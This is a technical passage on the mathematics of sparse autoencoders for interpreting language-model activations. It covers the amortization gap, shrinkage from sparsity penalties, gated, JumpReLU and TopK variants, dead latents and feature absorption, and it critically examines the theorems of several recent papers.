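In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained an SAE with 16,896 latents, about 36 of them active on average, on a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small. If the network really had 16,896 features with 36 active at a time, K log(n/K) would be about 220. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a constant of about 2 fits the synthetic experiments, which raises the requirement to about 440 dimensions, still well below the layer's 768.

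The cruder condition, which is based on the largest overlap between any two directions, however, cannot guarantee uniqueness for more than 14 active features, because any 16,896 directions in 768 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.035. Recovery at this scale therefore depends on the directions being well spread, and keeping the largest overlap small is not enough to ensure it. These counts also come from the SAE, and the network may have more features than the SAE has latents.

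Klindt and colleagues add two practical difficulties. Compressed sensing assumes that W_p is known, but an SAE has to learn the directions from the activations. Finding the sparsest code is also NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Practical methods approximate the sparsest code, usually with an L1 penalty.

### Why one encoding step is not enough

An SAE avoids this optimization by training an encoder once and applying it to every activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) therefore describes an SAE as an amortized approximation to sparse coding. The amortization gap is the resulting loss of accuracy compared with the best sparse code.

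O'Neill and colleagues prove that this gap cannot be zero when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. Let A = W_enc W_p, so that A_ij is the effect of feature j on the pre-activation of latent i. When feature i is active alone, latent i is correct only if A_ii = 1. When feature j is also active, the pre-activation becomes x_i + A_ij x_j, which is correct only if A_ij = 0. An encoder that is correct on every pair therefore needs A to be the identity matrix, which has rank n. But W_p maps the n features to only n_p dimensions, so the rank of A is at most n_p, which is less than n.

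The encoder and decoder weights can differ here, so the interference does not come from tying them. O'Neill and colleagues prove this for ReLU without offsets. The same steps work for TopK and JumpReLU, because both leave the values they keep unchanged. An offset doesn't help if strengths vary, since adding a non-zero constant would make the estimated strength wrong when a feature is active alone.

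The rank also determines how large the interference must be. If A has ones on its diagonal, the average square of its other entries is at least

(n − n_p) / (n_p(n − 1)).

For three features in a plane, this minimum is 1/4, which is the square of the triangle's overlaps of −1/2. No other encoder that reads lone features correctly has less interference by this measure. For 16,896 features in 768 dimensions, the typical entry is at least 0.035. With 35 other features active at similar strengths and random signs, the interference on a latent would be about 21% of its feature's strength, which is enough to matter but would rarely make a strong feature vanish.

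The theorem shows that a one-step encoder must fail on some sparse inputs, but O'Neill and colleagues stress that the encoder may still succeed on most inputs from a favourable distribution. Earlier proofs of recovery by autoencoders assume such a distribution and initial weights close to the true ones. The theorem's argument also does not cover encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

The researchers measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per input. They scored each method by the average correlation between each true feature and its best-matching latent. When they supplied the true decoder directions, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's. Optimizing the latents separately for each input, starting from the SAE's output, gave the highest score. When the methods also had to learn the directions,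 sparse coding beat the SAE by over 10%. Its advantage was larger in settings where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible, as we would expect if the encoder limits the SAE's performance.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports a much wider gap. Above the compressed-sensing threshold, optimizing separately for each input achieved nearly perfect correlation, while SAEs stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 however many dimensions were available. Replacing a trained SAE's encoder with an iterative one did not close the gap, because the SAE's decoder directions were not good enough. An iterative method that learned its own directions did far better. The repair in the triangle example starts from the correct directions, so it is too optimistic as a guide to practice. A weak encoder during training probably also makes the decoder learn worse directions, which a better encoder added afterwards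 does not correct.

Evidence from language models is mixed. On GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues asked another language model to describe 500 latents from each method and then to predict, from the description, where each latent would activate. The median score (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) was 0.83 with the extra hidden layer and about 0.6 for the SAE. Iterative sparse coding also scored about 0.6, and its reconstruction error was higher than the SAE's. The researchers suspect poor tuning. The experiment supports a more flexible encoder, but not iterative coding in particular. The score measures how well descriptions predict activations, so it is weak evidence of whether the latents have the right strengths.

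### Reweighting the loss

Cui and colleagues propose to change the loss and leave the encoder as it is. Their reweighted SAE multiplies the reconstruction error in each dimension of the activation by a weight before squaring it:

E‖Γ(x_p − x̂_p)‖²,

where Γ is a diagonal matrix with the n_p weights. Theorem 5 repeats the earlier derivation with this loss. At W_m = W_p^T, the reweighted loss minus the recovery loss is

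E[e^T (W_p^T Γ² W_p − I) e].

Unlike G − I, the matrix in the middle is now adjustable. The weights should bring W_p^T Γ² W_p close to the identity, so that the loss approximately measures recovery. Cui and colleagues recommend large weights for nearly monosemantic dimensions and small weights for polysemantic ones. Because monosemanticity can't be observed directly, they use the variance of each dimension as a proxy and raise it to a tunable power α.

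The theorem is correct, but it gives little reason to expect that reweighting improves recovery.

No choice of weights can make W_p^T Γ² W_p equal the identity, because its rank is at most n_p and the identity has rank n. The squared distance between the two, summed over all entries, is therefore at least n − n_p. With 200 features in 20 dimensions, this minimum is 180. Setting every weight to zero, which makes the loss useless, gives 200, so the best weights reduce the squared distance by at most 10%. Reweighting also leaves the free directions of error unpenalized, because if W_p e is zero then so is Γ W_p e. In the opposite-pair example, the reweighted loss is 0 and the squared recovery error is 1.28 for every choice of weights.

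The rule for choosing weights has a separate problem. It comes from an equation that gives each feature its own weight, multiplying the overlap G_ij by γ_i². But the weights belong to dimensions, of which there are fewer than features, and each dimension usually contributes to many overlaps. The correct entry for features i and j is

Σ_d γ_d² W_di W_dj,

where W_di is the component of feature i's direction in dimension d. The triangle shows the difference. Feature 1 points straight up and the other two point down to either side. Reducing the squared weight of the horizontal dimension to 1/3 removes the overlap between features 2 and 3. It also halves their squared lengths and leaves both of their overlaps with feature 1 at −1/2. The squared distance from the identity is 1.5 before the change and 1.5 after it.

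Reweighting can reduce the distance without improving recovery. On the triangle, giving both dimensions a squared weight of 2/3 reduces the distance from 1.5 to 1, the lowest possible value. But this multiplies the loss of every SAE by 2/3, so the same SAE still minimizes the loss and its latents are as wrong as before. Theorem 5 compares two losses at fixed weights W_p^T, where the recovery loss doesn't depend on Γ. To improve recovery, Γ would have to move the minimum to different SAE weights with a smaller e, and the theorem does not address where the minimum moves.

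Cui and colleagues suggest two other designs. One replaces the diagonal Γ with a triangular matrix and uses the SAE's weights as an estimate of W_p, but the limit on rank applies to any matrix Γ. The other adds a penalty that pushes the trace of W_p^T Γ² W_p towards n. The unweighted loss already meets that target when the directions have length 1.

Reweighting may still help in practice for a different reason. When an SAE cannot reconstruct everything, the weights influence where it makes errors. In a test on the language model Pythia-160M, another model predicted each latent's activations from a description of that latent. Weighting with α = 1 raised the average accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 percentage points, with gains of 0.8 to 6.9 points across the 12 layers. This is evidence that the latents became easier to describe, but it does not test Theorem 5, which is about the strengths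 of features that nobody can observe in Pythia.

### Zero loss without any recovered feature

So far we have assumed that the decoder is W_p, so its directions are right and only the strengths might be wrong. But a low reconstruction loss does not guarantee the right directions either, as the earlier example from Tang and colleagues shows.

In the limit of extreme sparsity, their Theorem 3.4 gives the exact condition for zero loss:

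w_d = W_dec σ(W_enc w_d)

for every feature direction w_d. The condition does not require any latent to correspond to a feature.

An SAE can reach zero loss even if its encoder weights are random and it has learned only its decoder. If there are many more latents than features and no two features point in exactly opposite directions, a ReLU gives each feature direction its own pattern of active latents, and these patterns are normally linearly independent. We can then solve a set of linear equations for a decoder that turns each pattern back into the right direction. Many decoders can satisfy these equations. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, with 1,000 features and 16,000 latents, the decoder has 16 times as many weights as there are equations.

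Their Theorem 3.2 shows why such a decoder is easy to find. As long as each latent responds to a fixed set of features, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held constant. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck. Training can quickly fit a decoder to a bad encoder and then stop there, as in the earlier example with a dead latent.

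The random encoder activates about half of its latents on every input, so a limit on L0 would rule it out. This is consistent with BatchTopK's large advantage over ReLU on the same benchmark, and with the compressed-sensing argument that low reconstruction error is informative only if the code is sparse. However, Klindt and colleagues note that SAEs do not always extract the same features from run to run, although sparse coding theory predicts a unique answer under suitable conditions. They suggest that imperfect optimization and one-step encoders may be responsible.

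Tang and colleagues' remedy is feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that ties some latents to known feature directions. This leaves fewer ways to reach zero loss. They count a feature as recovered if an encoder direction has a similarity above 0.95 with the true one. On features that were not anchored, the method raised recovery from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK, but recovery for ReLU stayed at 0%.

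In a further test in the same paper, ReLU's recovery rose from 0% to 85.5% after 100 of the 1,000 features were anchored. But the average similarity between a feature and its best match was only 0.29. The average would be much higher if 85.5% of features had scored above 0.95, so the test must either have used a far more lenient threshold or contain an error.

Anchoring also requires some known true directions. For image embeddings from the vision model CLIP, Tang and colleagues used the average embedding of each image class in place of true directions. With 30 classes as anchors, a TopK SAE matched 24% of the remaining class averages, compared with none before anchoring. The test cannot show whether CLIP itself uses these averages as features.

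## Shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty

Overlap can weaken latent activations even when an SAE trains on reconstruction loss alone. Many SAEs also have an L1 penalty, which lowers them for a separate reason.

### One feature, then two

Suppose an input contains a single feature of strength a, and its latent writes along the right direction with length 1. If the latent's activation is z, the training loss on this input is

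½(a − z)² + λz,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Starting from the correct value z = a, a small reduction adds almost no reconstruction error, because the error is squared, but it lowers the penalty in proportion. The loss stops falling when the error a − z reaches λ, so the best value is

z = a − λ,

or zero if a is below λ. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 reads 0.9, a feature of strength 0.3 reads 0.2, and a feature of strength 0.08 vanishes. Every surviving feature loses the same amount, so weak features lose a larger share. (Some papers leave out the ½, which halves the shrinkage for the same λ.)

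If the decoder directions can have any length, training can halve every latent and double the length of every decoder direction, which halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues fix the length at 1 in the gated SAE paper. Another option is to multiply each latent by the length of its decoder direction before adding up the penalty. Both methods prevent the rescaling but leave the shrinkage in place.

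Now suppose that two features with overlap ρ are active, and their latents fall short by e₁ and e₂. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for each latent gives

e₁ + ρe₂ = λ and ρe₁ + e₂ = λ,

so both latents lose λ/(1 + ρ). At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 with no overlap, 0.2 at ρ = −0.5 and 0.07 at ρ = +0.5. Negative overlap makes the penalty's bias worse because the two shortfalls partly cancel in the activation, so lowering both latents together costs less reconstruction error. It also raises the strength that a feature needs to avoid vanishing, from λ to λ/(1 + ρ).

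For any larger set of active features whose latents all stay above zero, the shortfalls are

e = λ G_A⁻¹ **1**,

where G_A is the part of the overlap matrix for those features and **1** is a list of ones. The sum of the latents always falls, but an individual latent can rise. If feature 1 has an overlap of 0.6 with each of two perpendicular features and λ = 0.1, the latents for the perpendicular features come out 0.14 too low and the latent for feature 1 comes out 0.07 too high. Its direction lies between the other two, so it can replace some of both at a lower total penalty.

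The same bias occurs in the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996 as a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The penalty sets some coefficients to zero and shrinks the rest, hence the name "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) explain how SAEs relate to the lasso in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. With the decoder held fixed, finding the latents for each activation is a separate lasso problem, in which the decoder directions are the predictors and the latents are the coefficients. The encoder approximates the solution in one step.

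### Telling the two causes apart

Overlap and the penalty can have similar-looking results, as the three arrows for French, code and law show. The third column below gives the latents of an SAE with weights W_p^T and no penalty. The fourth gives the exact lasso solution for the same directions at λ = 0.1, which no encoder could improve on.

| Input | True strengths | One-step encoder, no penalty | Exact solution with penalty |
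|---|---|---|---|
| A French novel | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| A French comment in a program | 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |

On the French comment, the French latent's activation is 0.8 whether the cause is the penalty or overlap. The novel lets us tell the causes apart, because the penalty shrinks a feature that occurs alone and overlap does not. They also need different remedies, because lowering λ toward zero brings the values in the last column closer to the true strengths but does not affect those in the third column.

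Removing the penalty would not work, because the reconstruction loss alone does not favour a sparse code. An SAE needs a constraint on how many latents are active, but not on how strong they are. The L1 penalty acts on both because a ReLU latent expresses both in one number. A value above zero means the feature is present, and the size of the value is the estimated strength.

### Gated SAEs

A gated SAE computes a gate and a magnitude for each latent. The gate is open when its pre-activation is positive, and the magnitude is the output of a ReLU. The latent's activation is the magnitude if the gate is open and zero if it is closed.

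The gate's open-or-closed decision has no useful gradient, so the reconstruction error can't train the gate's weights through it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the gate through its pre-activations instead. They apply the L1 penalty to the positive pre-activations. This penalty alone would close every gate, so they add a second reconstruction error, computed as if the gate pre-activations were the latents, which keeps the gate open for features that help reconstruction. The pre-activations still shrink, but this does no direct harm because the output uses only their sign. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken values don't influence the decoder's directions. Performance fell when the researchers unfroze it.

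The gate and the magnitude share a direction and differ only in scale and offset, which saves parameters. The second reconstruction adds 50% to the compute needed for each training update.

The penalty still determines which features count as present. In the ideal case, the gate stays closed for a lone feature weaker than the lasso's cut-off, and negative overlap still raises that cut-off. Gating therefore corrects the strengths only of features that survive the cut-off.

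### JumpReLU with an L0 penalty

A gated SAE whose gating and magnitude encoders share directions is mathematically equivalent to an SAE with a JumpReLU activation. The threshold determines whether a feature is present, and a value above the threshold gives the feature's strength. In the later JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues train this threshold directly and replace the L1 penalty with L0, so every active latent adds the same λ to the loss regardless of its strength.

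In the one-feature example, setting the latent to zero now lowers the penalty by λ and raises the reconstruction error by ½a². The latent should be active if a exceeds √(2λ), and its best value is then a. Setting λ to 0.005 puts the cut-off at 0.1, the same as under the earlier L1 penalty, but a feature of strength 0.3 gives a latent value of 0.3 instead of 0.2.

An L0 penalty is harder to train with because a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the same latents active, so the penalty's gradient on any one input is zero. The average penalty over many inputs changes smoothly, since a few pre-activations always lie close to the threshold. The researchers estimate the slope of this average from the pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. The gradient of the L0 term affects only the thresholds, and the other weights learn from reconstruction error alone.

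JumpReLU SAEs still set feature activations below the threshold to zero. They also have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs do, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents.

### TopK

TopK autoencoders need no sparsity penalty because, on each input, they keep the k largest pre-activations unchanged and set the rest to zero. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus an auxiliary term against dead latents. Makhzani and Frey (2013) introduced the TopK rule for image classification in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* brought it to large language models, partly to avoid L1's bias.

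The number k is the same for every token, but the number of features present varies. If more than k features are present, the weakest are dropped, and if fewer are present, spurious latents can fill the remaining places.

Researchers still choose TopK for this reason. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses it so that the SAE can learn "precise feature strengths" without pressure from a penalty. TopK does remove that pressure, but the strengths may still be imprecise. On the French comment, an encoder with weights W_p^T has pre-activations of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. TopK with k = 2 and a ReLU returns (0.8, 0, 0), the same as ReLU alone. Gated and JumpReLU encoders also compute every latent in a single step, so they have an amortization gap too.

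### Fine-tuning after training

Researchers can also correct shrinkage in a trained L1 SAE. They freeze the parts that determine which latents fire, drop the penalty, and train a correction for each latent to reduce reconstruction error. If the encoder weren't frozen, training it further without the penalty could make the code dense.

A scaling factor alone can't undo a constant subtraction. If the penalty reduces strengths of 1 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.2, the best single factor is 1.13, which gives 1.02 and 0.23. The larger value is now slightly too high, and the smaller is still well below 0.3. Adding 0.1 whenever the latent is active recovers both.

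The gated SAE paper tests this kind of correction by learning a scale and shift for each latent of a frozen L1 SAE. The correction removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the gated SAE's advantage in reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the L1 penalty also leads to worse encoder and decoder directions, which adjusting latent strengths cannot fix. The correction also cannot activate a latent that the original SAE left at zero.

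All four remedies still favour codes with few active latents. According to *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, an objective that combines sparsity with reconstruction can by itself favour merging, splitting and absorption. Correcting the strengths therefore does not protect against those errors.

### Dead latents as a geometric instability

Removing the L1 penalty can make dead latents more common. Under TopK, a latent outside the top k receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so one that is never selected cannot improve. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures. Two changes reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents: initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and adding an auxiliary loss that trained dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active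 ones.

Chaudhry and colleagues call the death of latents "feature starvation" and argue that it has the same geometric origin as shrinkage. They start from the lasso solution's sensitivity to small changes in the activation. Two active directions with an overlap of 0.99 are nearly parallel, so the activation barely determines how to divide its length between them. A small change in the activation can change the latents by ten times as much. In general, the sensitivity grows as the smallest eigenvalue of G_A approaches zero.

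The shrinkage formula also contains the inverse of G_A. For two features, the smallest eigenvalue of G_A is 1 − |ρ|. The latents trade off against each other unpredictably near ρ = +1 and shrink together near ρ = −1. At ρ = −0.99, each would lose 100λ, although most features would reach zero long before losing that much.

A one-layer encoder can reproduce such a steep response only with very large weights. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent keeps the weights too small for this and instead pushes the pre-activations of the unstable latents below zero, where the ReLU has zero slope, so the latents receive no gradient and stay dead. They do not prove that the latents die this way. They also call the lasso solution discontinuous, but it is unique and changes continuously, even if steeply, unless decoder directions coincide or satisfy special linear relations.

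Their proposed loss, the adaptive elastic net, is

½‖x_p − x̂_p‖² + λ₁ Σ w_i z_i + λ₂ Σ z_i².

The squared term stabilizes the solution. The weights w_i are meant to remove shrinkage by penalizing established latents less than inactive ones. Each weight is the ratio of a reference level to the latent's running average activation, raised to a power and kept between 0.01 and 10. The reference level is the mean of that running average over the most active 5% of latents. Training begins with equal weights so that latents that start poorly don't die immediately.

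Chaudhry and colleagues prove two stability guarantees for fixed weights. First, the curvature of the loss in the active latents is at least 2λ₂, even if their directions are almost parallel. Second, the best code never changes by more than 1/(2√(2λ₂)) times the change in the activation. With the λ₂ = 10⁻⁴ they used on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, this limit is about 35, so the code can still change fairly sharply with the activation.

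A third theorem states that the method finds the right latents and eliminates L1 shrinkage. It assumes that

- every true feature has an average activation above some fixed minimum,
- the running averages converge to those of an ideal code, and
- the penalty becomes negligible for true features and unlimited for all others.

The last two assumptions come close to assuming the result. The theorem also identifies only which latents are used somewhere in the data, not which should be active on a given token. Once all the useful latents are exempt from the L1 penalty, little keeps the code sparse on each input. For a single feature of strength 1 in the pentagon of five directions, the ideal code approaches 0.84 for the right latent and 0.26 for each of its two neighbours as λ₂ becomes small, so the right latent is still too weak even without the L1 term.

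The practical version falls further short of what was promised. No latent outside the most active 5% can exceed the reference level, so at least 95% of latents have a weight of about 1 or more and receive roughly the full penalty λ₁ or more. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the wider use of latents to a heavier penalty on frequently active ones, but their formula gives those latents a lighter penalty.

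The method often reduced starvation. With about 128 active latents on Llama, 39% of its latents were dead, compared with 80% for TopK. On the smaller Pythia-70M, it had fewer dead latents than TopK at 32 active latents (1.3% against 13.9%) but more at 16 (6.6% against 2.3%). The TopK baseline ran without its usual auxiliary loss, which makes the comparison less informative. Since TopK has no L1 penalty, its dead latents cannot come from an unstable L1 solution. The paper instead explains them by competition between similar latents, in which the same few are selected every time.

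*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* traces many deaths to the start of training instead. In some models, a few dimensions of the activation have a large mean compared with their variation. This shifts each latent's initial pre-activations up or down by a nearly constant amount, so some latents never fire. The size of the mean relative to the variation predicted initial death rates across 454 combinations of model and layer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for TopK and 0.82 for ReLU. Subtracting the mean beforehand eliminated these deaths in every model tested. Overlap between directions may still cause latents to die later in training, but researchers comparing SAEs have to rule out the simpler effect of the mean first.

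### Why a short reconstruction proves little

In a trained language model, researchers have to look for shrinkage in the reconstruction. The simplest measure is the norm ratio, the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the activation, averaged over inputs. Even an SAE trained without a sparsity penalty should have a ratio below 1, so a ratio below 1 is not enough to show that the penalty caused shrinkage.

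To see why, suppose that a reconstruction points 26 degrees away from the activation, so that the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. If both have length 1, the squared error is 0.2. Shortening the reconstruction to 0.9 lowers the error to 0.19, the minimum for that direction. The best length for any imperfect direction is shorter than the activation, so training on reconstruction error alone produces short reconstructions. More generally, if the overall scale is optimal,

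E‖x̂_p‖² = E‖x_p‖² − E‖x_p − x̂_p‖².

An SAE that leaves 10% of the squared length unexplained should therefore have a norm ratio of about √0.9, or 0.95. Chaudhry and colleagues use a similar ratio that sums absolute coordinates instead of squares. A TopK SAE on Pythia-70M that explained 90% of the variance scored 0.954 on this ratio.

The gated SAE paper avoids the problem with the relative reconstruction bias, γ. Its inverse, 1/γ, is the factor by which one should multiply all the reconstructions to minimize the squared error. Solving for it gives

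γ = E‖x̂_p‖² / E[x̂_p · x_p].

A value below 1 means that longer reconstructions would be more accurate. Four cases show that the objection applies to the norm ratio but not to γ.

| Reconstruction | Norm ratio | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, 10% too short | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 26 degrees off, at the best length | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 26 degrees off, as long as the activation | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Exact, but with the wrong latents | 1.00 | 1.00 |

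If the activation is rescaled to fit the reconstruction, instead of the reconstruction to fit the activation, the second row gives 0.81 and the objection applies again. Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Sam Marks with finding an error in their original derivation of γ.

If an SAE has fully minimized reconstruction error, γ is 1, because otherwise training could have reduced the error further by rescaling all of the reconstructions. A lower value therefore indicates another term in the loss or incomplete training. But γ can't reliably measure shrinkage from overlap. In the earlier opposite-pair example, γ is 1 because the reconstruction is exact, even though two latents' activations are far too low.

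A large constant part of the activation can also hide shrinkage, because the decoder's offset reproduces that part without any latents. Suppose the constant part has length 3 and is perpendicular to a feature of strength 1 that the autoencoder reconstructs at strength 0.8. The constant part then raises γ from 0.8 to 0.98. Subtracting the mean activation from both the activation and the reconstruction before computing γ prevents this.

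## Why a sparsity objective favours absorption

Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs still limit how many latents are active. When one feature implies another, that limit alone favours absorption.

### One parent and one child

Let the perpendicular unit vectors u and v be the directions of a parent feature and its child. In the example from Chanin and colleagues, u stands for "starts with S" and v for "short". If every feature present has strength 1, the word "sun" has the activation u and the word "short" has u + v.

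A faithful SAE has decoder directions u and v and uses two latents for "short", each with activation 1, so L0 and L1 are both 2. An absorbing SAE keeps u for the parent latent but gives the child latent the direction (u + v)/√2, which also has length 1. The child latent alone, with activation √2, then reconstructs "short" exactly, so L0 is 1 and L1 is about 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct "sun" with the parent latent alone.

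For this to work, the parent latent must be silent on "short", which the encoder achieves by subtracting v.

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Value on "sun" | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | u − v | u | 1 | 0 |
| Child | √2 v | (u + v)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 |

The parent latent's decoder matches the true parent feature and the child latent's encoder matches the true child feature, so checking only those two directions will not reveal the absorption.

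With tied weights and a ReLU, an SAE cannot absorb in this way. A latent that reconstructs "sun" on its own must have direction u, so it also activates on "short", with the same value. The theory of Cui and colleagues assumes tied weights and features that occur independently, and either assumption rules out absorption. A TopK SAE can absorb even with tied weights, because it keeps only the k largest latents. With k = 1, it keeps the child latent on "short", where the child's value is 1.41 and the parent's is 1, and the parent latent on "sun", where the parent's value is 1 and the child's is 0.71.

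Absorption can also be partial. If the child latent writes along v + δu, rescaled to length 1, and the parent latent reads along u − δv, then on "short" the parent latent has activation 1 − δ and the child latent has activation √(1 + δ²).

| δ | Parent latent | Child latent | L0 | L1 | Squared reconstruction error | Squared recovery error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
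| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 2 | 1.62 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.17 |

L1 falls steadily as δ grows, so an L1 penalty pushes the weights towards absorption from the start. L0 stays at 2 until the parent latent reaches zero. An L0 penalty therefore favours full absorption over a faithful code but does not favour the steps in between.

TopK has no penalty, and with k = 2 both SAEs reconstruct "short" exactly. With k = 1, the faithful SAE must leave out one of the two features, which gives a squared error of 1, while the absorbing SAE still has no error. Real SAEs have a larger k, but many features compete for the k places, and absorbing one feature frees a place for another.

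### The cheapest dictionary

The sparsest pair of decoder directions for a parent and its child is the absorbing one, which contains the parent direction u and the joint direction u + v but not the child's own direction v. If decoder directions have length 1, the latent values that exactly reconstruct an activation must sum to at least its length, by the triangle inequality. The sum equals that length only if every active latent points along the activation. The activation for "sun" points along u and the one for "short" points along u + v, so L1 is lowest for both words only if the dictionary has a latent in each of those directions. L0 favours the same pair, because every non-zero activation needs at least one latent and this pair uses only one for each word.

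The same argument applies to features that aren't in a hierarchy. Given enough latents, the code with the lowest sparsity penalty has a separate latent for every combination of features that occurs. Two independent features form three combinations (u, v and u + v), so this code needs three latents where a faithful one needs two. A parent and its child form only two combinations, so merging them takes no extra latent. Absorption therefore requires features that occur together in a particular pattern, but it doesn't require superposition.

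Absorption lowers the average penalty by 0.59λP(both) under L1 and by λP(both) under L0, where P(both) is the probability that parent and child occur together. The reduction therefore depends on how often the child occurs, but not on how often the parent occurs alone. When both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, even a tiny reduction can determine which one is learned. Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in a toy model with λ = 0.00003 and a child present on 5% of inputs, where the reduction is less than one millionth. They also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of setup.

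The calculation changes if the child sometimes occurs without its parent. An absorbing SAE cannot rebuild v alone, because it would have to subtract u and latents cannot be negative. The nearest it can get leaves a squared error of ½. Under L1, the best child direction is then a compromise. Tilting it from v towards u saves penalty in proportion to the angle, whereas the error on lone children grows with the square of the angle. If the loss is the squared error plus λ times L1, the best tilt for small angles is about

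λ · P(both) / (2 · P(child only))

radians. If λ is 0.1 and the child occurs with its parent half the time, the best tilt is about 3 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for full absorption. An L1 penalty therefore causes slight merging whenever two features occur together, even if they are independent. A strict hierarchy removes the error that otherwise keeps the merging small.

Varying strengths also limit absorption. If the parent has strength a and the child has strength b, the parent latent must supply a − δb, which is impossible when a is less than δb. If the parent is always at least half as strong as the child, δ can reach 0.5 without reconstruction error, but a larger δ causes errors on some inputs. The parent latent can be fully inactive with an exact reconstruction only if the two strengths keep a fixed ratio. Partial absorption should therefore be common for features whose strengths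 vary freely.

At the other extreme, a parent may never occur without some child. For example, an SAE with a latent for every word that starts with S would not need a latent for the letter. A real SAE has too few latents for that, so it may give latents to some words and cover the rest with a general "starts with S" latent. The exceptions to the general latent then depend on which words happen to have their own latents, which could explain why the exceptions look arbitrary.

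### What overlap changes

Now suppose u and v have inner product ρ. The joint activation u + v has length √(2 + 2ρ), which is also the L1 norm of the absorbing code.

| Overlap ρ | L1, faithful | L1, absorbing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.27 |

Under L1, the incentive for absorption weakens as the overlap between u and v goes from negative to positive. If features that occur together tend to have similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues found for word lists, the L1 saving in language models may be smaller than in the perpendicular case. The L0 saving is one latent at any overlap. An encoder can still separate the two words as long as u and v are not parallel.

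Overlap also makes absorption harder to recognise. At ρ = −0.5, an SAE that reads along the true directions gives the parent latent a value of 0.5 on "short" without any absorption, the same value as in the half-absorbed case above, where the directions are perpendicular. The two cases differ in the child latent's decoder, which contains part of the parent feature only under absorption. But detecting this requires knowing the child's true direction, because overlap also affects how much the child's decoder resembles u.

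### Whether training gets trapped

Tang and colleagues instead explain absorption as training getting stuck at a partial minimum, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss as long as every latent keeps responding to the same features. Their loss has no sparsity penalty, so this explanation does not depend on absorption reducing that penalty.

In the two-latent example mentioned earlier, latent 1 responds to two perpendicular features and latent 2 is dead. Latent 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder weights (½, ½), which gives a total loss of 1, compared with 0 for a perfect SAE.

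Theorem 3.6 generalizes the example to two or more features, with at least as many latents as features. It covers activation patterns in which each feature activates exactly one latent and some latent responds to several features. If an encoder can produce such a pattern, then by the theorem there is a partial minimum with that pattern and a positive loss.

This is not always true. The proof concludes that the encoder's gradient is zero, but shows only that the gradient has no component along the encoder's own direction. The two-latent example works because both features have equal weight in the loss, where a feature's weight is the probability that it occurs alone times its mean squared strength. If feature 1 has twice the weight of feature 2, the best decoder for the encoder (1, 1) points along (2, 1). The best encoder for that decoder also points along (2, 1), and the next decoder points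 along (4, 1). Each round halves feature 2's component relative to feature 1's, so no partial minimum keeps both perpendicular features on latent 1. Training can still get stuck because latent 2 remains dead, which leaves feature 2 without a latent, but latent 1 becomes monosemantic.

Theorem 3.8 applies the idea to hierarchies in which a parent concept is present exactly when at least one of its sub-concepts is present. Its main assumption is that some encoder has one latent per parent, which responds to all of that parent's sub-concepts (at least two) and to no others. Under this assumption, for any parent, there is another encoder in which the original latent responds to all but one of the sub-concepts and a new latent responds only to that one. For example, a "dog" latent might fire for golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds, while border collies have a separate latent.

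The proof scales down the parent latent's encoder to stop the weakest sub-concept from activating it, but the scaling factor is too large. If the activation threshold is 0.2 and the weakest response is 0.4, the factor reduces that response to 0.3, which is still above the threshold. A smaller factor would work if one sub-concept were strictly weaker than the rest.

The theorem can fail for a ReLU without offsets, because its threshold is zero and scaling cannot bring a positive response down to zero. Suppose that one parent has sub-concepts at −10, 0 and 10 degrees in a plane, and another has sub-concepts at 170, 180 and 190 degrees. A ReLU latent fires for every direction less than 90 degrees from its encoder, so one latent can cover all three sub-concepts of either parent. But a latent that fires at 10 degrees and not at 0 also fires at 170, and one that fires at −10 and not at 0 also fires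 at 190. No latent can fire at 0 without also firing at 10 or −10. So none of the first parent's sub-concepts can have a latent to itself.

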